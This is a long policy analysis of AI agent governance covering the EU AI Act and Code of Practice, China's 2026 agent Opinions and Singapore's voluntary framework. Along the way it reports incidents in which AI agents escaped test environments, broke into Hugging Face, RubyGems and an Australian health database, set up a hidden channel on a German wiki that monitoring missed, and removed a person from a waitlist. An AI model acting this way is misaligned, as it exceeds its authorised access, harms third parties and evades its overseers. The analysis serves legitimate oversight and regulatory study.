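The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

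The duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing makes compliance easier to show, because the AI Office can focus on checking whether a signatory follows the code's measures. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the code also has a drawback for providers, because it makes a failure to report on time much easier to establish. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a company could argue for a long time about what that means, but the code sets a deadline in days.

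Under the Act, providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these models exists. The code has less legal force than such a standard, which creates a presumption of compliance that a regulator has to overcome. Keeping to the code is only useful evidence of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a signatory did so and still broke the law.

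Even the code leaves a lot open. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk, but its measure on allocating these roles still needed clarification more than a year after the code came out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study from October that addresses this, separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. For a cybersecurity test, this might mean that one manager owns the risk of an escape, another team monitors the test, someone independent checks the arrangements and the board supervises them all. A clear division of responsibility ought to catch mistakes like Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner.

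### Which incidents a developer has to report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke the law. Soares says the Act required a report, whereas Euractiv notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

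The definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. RubyGems lost four days of new registrations and had to clean up hundreds of files. That is a real burden for a non-profit registry, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether it amounts to "serious harm to property". The facts are also in dispute, since OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

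The code is more specific, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Its shortest deadline is two days. After the first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The five-day rule would fit the Hugging Face case well, but it would fit RubyGems only if the researchers' account is correct.

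The German wiki incident is harder to classify. Nobody stole anything or demonstrated measurable harm, but a regulator would surely want to know about agents that set up their own message channel on somebody else's website. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode does not fit cleanly into the code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. News reports disagree about whether OpenAI told the Commission. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relying on Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to give its date.

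A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster and disclosed some further cases. To encourage reporting, the Commission makes clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

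### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from model providers, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

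A company can also be fined for obstructing an inquiry. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The EU can also enforce the rules against American developers, because providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules, in force since 10 August, for access to models, the choice of outside experts and a company's right to respond before it is fined.

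Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already talking to the two companies about the break-ins on 31 July, two days before its powers began. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks they were less simple than that suggests. More than 30 providers received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission has not published a full list, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers did not get a request because they had been in close dialogue with the Commission for months.

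The requests about the most advanced models dealt with security, independent testing and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, so the summer's incidents had clearly influenced them. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published their training-data summaries.

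In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

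The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model by early December. Four months is not long for a regulator that has to gather evidence and hear the companies' side, so the lack of fines or restrictions is weak evidence about whether the powers work. So far, the Commission has made companies answer questions that they could previously decline. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups ask it to go further and use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

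Verification requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in the summer that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people and the whole AI Office more than 140. The two counts of the unit may use different dates or definitions, but the difference is small. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Outside experts can help with evaluations, but a small office will still have to rely heavily on what companies tell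 it.

### Whether the rules reach a model still in testing

The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. On this view, OpenAI's duties covered its prototype long before the model reached Hugging Face, whether or not the company planned to release it.

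The Act's notification rule supports the Commission's position. A developer must notify the Commission on learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. This rule would be odd if the law did not cover a model until its sale. The purpose of the duties also supports the Commission's position, because a company can hardly assess the risks of a release if it starts afterward.

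The Act's definitions suggest otherwise. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation", built around when a product is placed on the market or put into service. Huxiu's analysis notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, meaning that they supply it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. If a model is never placed on the market, it is hard to identify either a regulated model or a provider.

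Article 2(8) adds a general exemption for research, testing and development before market placement. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, so the model's escape into a company's systems does not clearly count as such a trial, even though it caused damage there.

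The two positions differ less when the developer later sells the model. One could read the Act to mean that the sale triggers the duties, and that the developer must then show it managed the risks from pre-training onwards. The Commission could then examine the training phase, though later than it would like. This reading would not cover a prototype that stays inside the company.

The Hugging Face incident may not settle the argument, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and OpenAI's duties for that flagship model did not stop when the company ran another test. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. A break-in by an unreleased prototype alone would be a much harder case. The prototype's origins might then matter, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines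 on general-purpose models treat later versions that a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a prototype shares that run with a model on sale, the Commission can say that the model is already on the market. OpenAI said that its prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not establish whether the two share a pre-training run.

Even if the Commission won the argument about scope, it could not use withdrawal or recall, which are strong measures against a product, on a model that was never for sale. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. But the powers he listed were for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin is more doubtful. He points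 out that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another, and OpenAI did deactivate its prototype. He would like regulators to specify which precautions they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the safety problem.

The AI Office can still ask about an escaped prototype indirectly, through the models the company already sells. A company that sells a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce that model's risks, and signatories of the code have promised to reassess them after a serious incident. If a prototype escapes because the company's test environments are poor, the same environments are probably unsafe for the models it sells. The Office can therefore ask about those environments without proving that the prototype itself is covered. This works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have models on the market, but would not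 work for a new company that had trained a powerful model and sold nothing.

Under the narrow reading, a developer also has fewer duties for a model it keeps in-house, however capable the model is. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, limits this somewhat. It exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and only if people's rights are not affected. A prototype that writes much of the code for a company's products might not meet the first condition, and one that breaks into a stranger's database might not meet the second.

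## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

Unlike the EU, China has a national policy written specifically for AI agents. Three government bodies issued the policy, titled *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, on 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (which regulates the internet), the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In Chinese government, "opinions" are policy documents that guide officials and rank below laws and regulations. These Opinions classify both the decisions an agent makes and the settings in which it works.

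### A plan to spread agents

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation of the Opinions, which define agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. The online shop's refund agent fits this definition, which sets no minimum for autonomy, capability or computing power. Read literally, the definition requires all five abilities, because they are joined with "and" in the Chinese original, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation. A simple agent without memory might therefore fall outside it, but this matters little as long as the document creates no duties of its own.

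The policy serves the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. The initiative aims for adoption of agents, new-generation smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because the target combines all of these, China could in principle meet it mostly with AI phones. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Opinions include 19 typical applications. They range from after-sales service and software development to credit checks, medical diagnosis and drafting court documents.

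An official also gave safety reasons for the policy in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), saying that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Opinions call for safety throughout research, development and deployment, and for measures against fraud and automated attacks. They therefore address both inappropriate development and use, though only in general terms.

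Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control are based on the assumption that agents have unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. These precautions are sensible, but they can fail, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident two months after the policy came out.

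### Who has authority over a decision

Item 6 of the Opinions distinguishes between decisions reserved to the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. The user must have the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them. The agent must stay within the user's authorisation.

The shop could divide its refund agent's work into these three kinds of decision. The owner might personally decide any change to the refund policy, require an employee's authorisation for payments above €50, and let the agent book couriers by itself. This is more precise than giving the whole agent a single level of autonomy, and it deals directly with permissions, which barely affect an agent's class under the EU AI Act.

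The law firm Hogan Lovells considers these boundaries a key regulatory development (*The month in 5 bytes*, 2026), but the Opinions call for clear boundaries without defining them. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans, and item 6 does not settle any of these cases.

It is also unclear what counts as authorisation. If a user can approve all future payments by ticking a box at installation, the agent will in practice make them alone, but if the user must approve each one, the agent saves much less work. The right to a final decision is similarly hard to apply to irreversible actions. Once an agent has deleted a database, the user can no longer decide whether to keep it, so the agent would have to ask beforehand, as Singapore's voluntary framework recommends for such actions.

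Item 6 also protects the user, who is not always the person with the most to lose. When an employer's agent rejects a job applicant, the employer is the user and has the final say. Item 6 gives the applicant no comparable right, although other parts of the Opinions and China's data protection law may help.

### Supervised sectors and self-regulated uses

Item 11 classifies agents by where they are used and what effects they could have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to decide which applications to permit. They are also to use testing, product recalls and filing, which means giving the authorities details of a system for their records.

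The Opinions give daily entertainment and office work as examples of lower-risk fields. Companies in these fields are to assess their own compliance and report information, while the platforms that host or distribute agents set rules for them. Industry associations and large companies are to write further rules together. The Opinions also propose voluntary credit evaluation, in which industry bodies rate firms on their conduct and take lawful disciplinary action against those that, for example, hide defects.

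The division resembles Europe's classification by field of use, but Chinese regulators would have more discretion. A provider that meets the EU's requirements may sell its agent for a high-risk use, whereas under item 11, Chinese regulators first decide whether a sensitive sector may use agents for a given task.

The full translation does not contain the three numbered risk levels or the 15 July 2026 enforcement date that some secondary reports describe. The idea of three levels may have come from the three kinds of decision in item 6, but these do not rank agents by risk.

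The July date belongs to separate rules on human-like AI services. According to aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI, those rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempt productivity assistants. The two policies are easy to confuse because "agent" has more than one meaning. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling custom "agents" before the rules took effect, but these were human-like characters, not software for processing refunds. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* also groups the agent policy with the human-like AI rules as developments of July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* lists only one event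 in the agent policy's timeline, its adoption on 8 May.

### Duties under existing law

The Opinions do not have the force of law, as Hogan Lovells points out. They set no fines, and much of the text consists of instructions to officials to "explore", "support" or "encourage" something. Even in sensitive sectors, regulators are to act in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards. A regulator that wants to order a recall therefore needs a legal basis outside the Opinions.

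Agent providers still have binding duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a system of general statutes, narrower rules for particular technologies, and technical standards. The statutes cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so the refund agent's provider and the shop must protect customers' names and addresses whatever the agent's risk class. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but the article mainly directs the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision.

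The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers need lawful training data, a complaints procedure and safeguards against unlawful content. Those whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. An agent that only pays a company's invoices might transfer millions without triggering these extra requirements. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, under rules backed by a mandatory national standard.

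China's rules partly cover dangerous development before release. The generative AI measures exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so they would probably not apply to an internal prototype. However, 2026 rules on ethics review require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some projects, including highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings, also need a review by outside experts. China therefore has a binding check on at least some unreleased agents, while it is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers internal prototypes. The Chinese check may be weak, because most projects go only to a committee that the developer set up.

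Regulators are actively enforcing the existing rules. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets include missing filings and labels. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. Other regulators handle their own fields, such as the health authorities for medical AI and the financial regulator for banks. A company that ignores the policy may still break one of these older rules, although none of this makes item 6 or item 11 enforceable.

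### Standards and pacts since May

Binding technical rules for agents would most likely come as mandatory national standards. China also has recommended standards, which regulators often use as a benchmark but cannot enforce directly. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security but set no deadline.

A national standard on connecting agents came out on 26 June. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported that it has seven parts and sets up a common identity system for agents. The identity system carries out part of the Opinions, which propose a registration platform with digital identities. Cao calls the standard a guideline, so it is probably recommended rather than mandatory. An identity could help an investigator trace an agent that has caused harm, but it does not limit what the agent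 may do.

Self-regulation has moved faster. In July, an internet industry association released a pact on how agents collect and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies signed it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that 20 organisations launched a broader convention on agents in November. Its eight measures include stronger security and user protection, but also faster deployment in industry. The founding companies accepted oversight by industry associations and the public.

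A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the November convention. Huawei and Alibaba both took part, and they may take it more seriously than an ordinary industry pledge because the ministry helped write the Opinions and oversees their industry. However, an injured customer cannot rely on this informal pressure in court.

Customers may get more help from the courts. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court applies fault-based liability to generative AI software. Showing harm is not enough, because the provider is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care, relative to users, when a system is more autonomous. So a provider that lets its agent pay refunds without approval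 might have to take more precautions than one whose agent only drafts them.

The government also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the framework and a practice guide on deploying agents as non-binding. The firm's list of Chinese AI rules includes the May policy but no later binding rules specifically on agents, and China appears to have issued none by early December.

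A general AI law is on the legislative plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 notes that no official draft has appeared. Articles in state media in April argued against such a law, partly because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, expects narrow laws to address typical risks while policy documents and later legislation settle the common legal issues.

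### What the mixed design gains and leaves open

Officials could issue this policy without waiting for a complete AI law, and they can revise it more easily than a statute. The policy spares makers of game companions and note-taking agents the cost of official testing. It also leaves decisions about specialised uses to regulators who know the field. A health authority, for example, can judge a diagnostic agent better than an internet regulator can.

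The policy may also influence behavior without fines. Wang thinks it is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, which need rules for trials and wider use. Many of these organizations answer to the state and buy software on a large scale. If a public hospital refuses to buy an untested agent, the vendor has a strong reason to test it, though no law on agents requires this.

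The largest gap is that the policy does not list the sensitive sectors. Item 11 names the authorities that decide which applications are acceptable within such a sector, but it does not specify who decides that a sector is sensitive, by what criteria, or how a company could challenge the decision. The four fields earmarked for mandatory standards are not a list of sensitive sectors, and they leave out finance, justice and energy, where Geopolitechs expects strict treatment. That forecast is reasonable, but a bank's supplier cannot determine its duties from it.

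A statute could fill this gap by classifying AI activities by field, as a draft law by scholars at Nanjing University does. The draft would treat activities in finance, healthcare, education, employment and several other fields as high-risk. It has no official status, and its broad categories would also lead to disputes about which activities they cover.

Many agents also fall between the two groups in item 11. A hospital's appointment agent does office work in a sector that is probably sensitive. A coding agent also does office work, which suggests the lightest treatment, yet it may have permission to delete a company's live database. Regulators could treat such an agent more strictly based on its "potential impacts", one of item 11's criteria, but the policy gives no method for weighing those impacts against the setting where the agent is used.

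The Opinions also do not connect the two classifications. For example, they could have required users in sensitive sectors to make all irreversible decisions themselves, while allowing office agents to make some alone. Instead, a regulator may add such a condition for one sector and omit it for another.

The policy asks health regulators to restrict medical agents, but it also promotes agents for diagnosis and treatment planning. Regulators under pressure to meet the 70% adoption target might approve uses too readily. But they also have a reason to be careful, because a serious accident in a hospital would slow adoption.

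More precise criteria may come from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. In a report that spring, it identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to aisafetychina. It wants six of them within the next year or two, including one that would classify agent applications by security.

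## Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents

China's Opinions leave open which decisions an agent may make alone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, has published detailed, voluntary advice on how firms can decide this for themselves. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May.

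### Advice for firms that use agents

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. The first covers assessing the risks of a planned use and limiting them in advance, mainly by restricting the agent's tools, data and autonomy. The second covers accountability. A firm should decide who is responsible for what and when a person must approve the agent's actions. The third covers technical controls, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. The fourth covers the people who use the agent. Firms should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and employees should keep enough skill to do the work by hand when it fails.

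The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Most of these organisations are deployers in EU terms, such as the online shop with its refund agent. The framework treats model developers mainly as suppliers with whom the shop should agree clear contracts, so it offers little protection against inappropriate development at an AI company. Its advice on test environments does apply to the summer's testing incidents. IMDA wants these environments to resemble real ones, but warns firms to weigh this realism against the danger of giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world.

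The framework sets no fines and gives no authority the power to inspect a firm. It consists largely of things that organisations "should consider". In May, the ministry told Parliament that it was leaving the framework voluntary because the uses of agents and the right safeguards are still evolving (MDDI, 2026). Teo made a similar point in July, saying that the errors and risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

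### The risk factors

IMDA lists factors that affect how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Five affect severity.

The first factor is how much error the field can tolerate. An agent that makes financial transactions has to be more accurate than one that summarises internal meetings. Under the May update, firms should also consider how many business processes depend on the agent, so a refund agent that sends data to a shop's accounts and stock records is riskier than one that no other process depends on.

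Access to sensitive data matters because an agent that sees only public information cannot leak anything confidential. The update adds that the risk grows if the agent has a lasting memory. A refund agent that remembers last week's cases could reveal one customer's address to another.

The scope of an agent's actions depends on whether it can change data or only read them, and on how many different things its tools let it do. An agent with read-only access to an order database, for example, cannot damage it. The scope is much wider for an agent that operates a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing, because it can do almost anything available on the screen.

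Reversibility is whether the firm can undo a mistake. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but nobody can recall an email sent to a customer. Under the update, firms should also treat an action as hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

Access to external systems affects the severity of harm because the agent may leak data to outsiders or overload their systems with requests. It also affects the likelihood of harm because text on a web page can contain hidden instructions that take over the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

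IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely an agent is to make a mistake, because an agent that follows a written procedure is more predictable than one that uses its own judgement at every step. How bad the mistake would be depends on other factors. The complexity of the task also affects likelihood, because pulling action points from a transcript leaves less room for error than applying a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests. Since May, the list of factors has also included agents from outside suppliers, whose workings a firm may be unable to see, and systems in which several agents interact.

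These factors can reveal risks that the EU's classification by intended purpose can miss. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was given the task of booking a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Booking a class is a harmless purpose, but a firm using Singapore's list would at least have asked what the agent could do on another company's system.

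However, IMDA assigns no points or weights to the factors and sets no thresholds, so they do not produce risk tiers. Two shops could rate the same refund agent differently, and nothing in the framework would show that either rating was wrong.

### Limits and approvals for a refund agent

A firm uses the assessment to set limits on the agent, starting by giving it only the tools and data its task requires. If the work follows a routine, the firm can fix the order of the steps. It should also be able to take the agent offline, and should use an isolated environment for risky tasks such as executing code. Employees should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves.

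Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Risk factor | Limit that software enforces | When an employee must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Little tolerance for error in payments | No refund above €50 | Every larger refund |
| Customers' personal data | Access only to the order in question, and no memory of closed cases | Requests involving another person's order |
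| Scope of actions | Read-only access to order records | Any correction to a record |
| Messages that nobody can recall | Standard wording for routine replies | Replies to threats of legal action |
| Autonomy and complexity | A fixed order of steps | Cases the procedure does not cover |

IMDA's framework offers support both for the €50 limit and for human approval of every refund. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. In its May answer, the ministry said more firmly that firms should not allow such actions without human review. Taken literally, this would require an employee to approve every refund and every message, so the shop would save little work. Elsewhere, however, IMDA describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount,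 and it concedes that constant supervision becomes impractical at scale.

Approval also loses its value if the employee stops paying attention. People tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while, which IMDA calls automation bias. The update suggests that firms measure how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves 400 refunds in a row, spending three seconds on each, is probably not reading them. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

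### An IT helpdesk and a coding assistant

The May update includes company case studies. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request and resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then created three tiers.

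About 60% of tickets are in the lowest tier, which includes password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who sent the ticket confirms it or objects, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software deployments.

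Dayos retired the old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs. IMDA gives no figures for wrong resolutions, overruled proposals or security incidents, so the case does not show whether the tiers are safe.

The lowest tier is especially open to doubt, because errors there can do lasting damage even though Dayos regards the tier's actions as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password back but cannot undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The agent also appears to classify each ticket itself, so if it mistakes a security change for a routine access request, the ticket goes to the tier without an engineer.

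The Chinese technology company Tencent contributed a case on CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use to plan, write, test and deploy software. By default, the agent may read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run commands or contact a website. Connections to outside tools have their own rules. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command would do, so that the engineer understands the request before approving it.

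Approval to run commands is permanent for that project or command, although a command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking for approval again when it finds one, even if the engineer has approved a similar command before. Users and organisations can also loosen or tighten the defaults for each project. This approach is a practical way to avoid the tedium of constant approvals, but the case study does not measure whether engineers catch more mistakes.

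Other contributors mainly report time saved. Cyber Sierra, for example, cut the time needed to fill in security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. A trial by Google and Singaporean agencies looked at the agents' mistakes instead. An agent helping people apply for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a "significant number of cases", though IMDA gives no percentage.

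### A code that nobody checks

IMDA revised the framework within four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies. Work on the standards for the EU's AI Act has been much slower, and most of them are still unfinished. In May IMDA also applied its advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with weak default security, and warned against installing it on devices that hold sensitive data. A starter kit for testing agents followed on 14 October. Chee reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reads, and whether it stays within its permissions.

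Some risk always remains after an assessment, and the framework's weakness is that IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. The firm deploying the agent has an interest in deciding that it is, and the people who might be harmed by the agent's mistakes have no part in the decision. The firm also does not have to publish its assessment or show it to anyone.

One case study shows how much room the framework leaves companies. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams, although IMDA advises giving agents the minimum. The company did restrict its first public-facing agent, and broad access for internal agents may be reasonable, but the framework does not discuss the conflict with IMDA's advice.

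A firm that wants an outside check can now hire one of five accredited testing companies. The accreditation assesses the testers' competence, as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* page explains, and does not certify the firms that deploy agents. The framework does not require firms to hire a tester or act on the results.

Neither the framework nor the ministry's answers to Parliament include figures on how many firms follow it or evidence that those firms have fewer incidents. The feedback from 60 companies shows interest but not compliance. According to The Edge Singapore, a government testing programme had examined 30 AI applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, but it began almost a year before the framework and was not limited to agents. Teo told Parliament in October that no agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent attacking its systems. This is reassuring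 about government networks but gives little indication of whether companies control their own agents.

### Laws that apply anyway

The government replies that a voluntary framework does not leave agents unregulated. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* likewise states that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In an answer that predates the framework, MDDI (2025) named data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting laws as covering many AI risks. If the refund agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop cannot defend itself by saying that the guidance on agents was optional.

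This reply is strongest where a specific law already covers the harm, and weaker where the law is new or its application to agents is uncertain. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) still described the Workplace Fairness Act, its main example for recruitment, as "upcoming". In August, a member of parliament asked what standard of care applied to firms whose agents act without human review. MDDI (2026) referred to the framework and its earlier answer but did not specify a standard. A court might use the framework to judge whether a firm had been careful enough, which would give the voluntary text some legal weight, but firms cannot rely on that yet.

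Singapore has gone furthest in finance. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that on 7 October the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They take effect a year later. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI from outside suppliers as well as their own. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than a statute, but a bank has more reason to heed its supervisor than the online shop has to heed IMDA. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

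MAS has also worked with banks and technology firms on a July white paper, which proposes automatic checkpoints that compare each planned action with the agent's mandate and risk limits before the agent takes it (Xinhua, *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance*, 2026). These checks suit agents that act too fast for a person to approve each step. MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, still considers the safeguards available to consumers too weak, and in November told people not to give agents their financial login details (Goh, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026).

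The ministry has not said what would make the framework binding. It named no triggers when asked in May, and in July it gave general criteria: how firms deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It is hard to judge whether measures work without data on uptake or incidents. In October, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database, the government said it was reviewing how to strengthen its rules and guidance for more autonomous systems, according to Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

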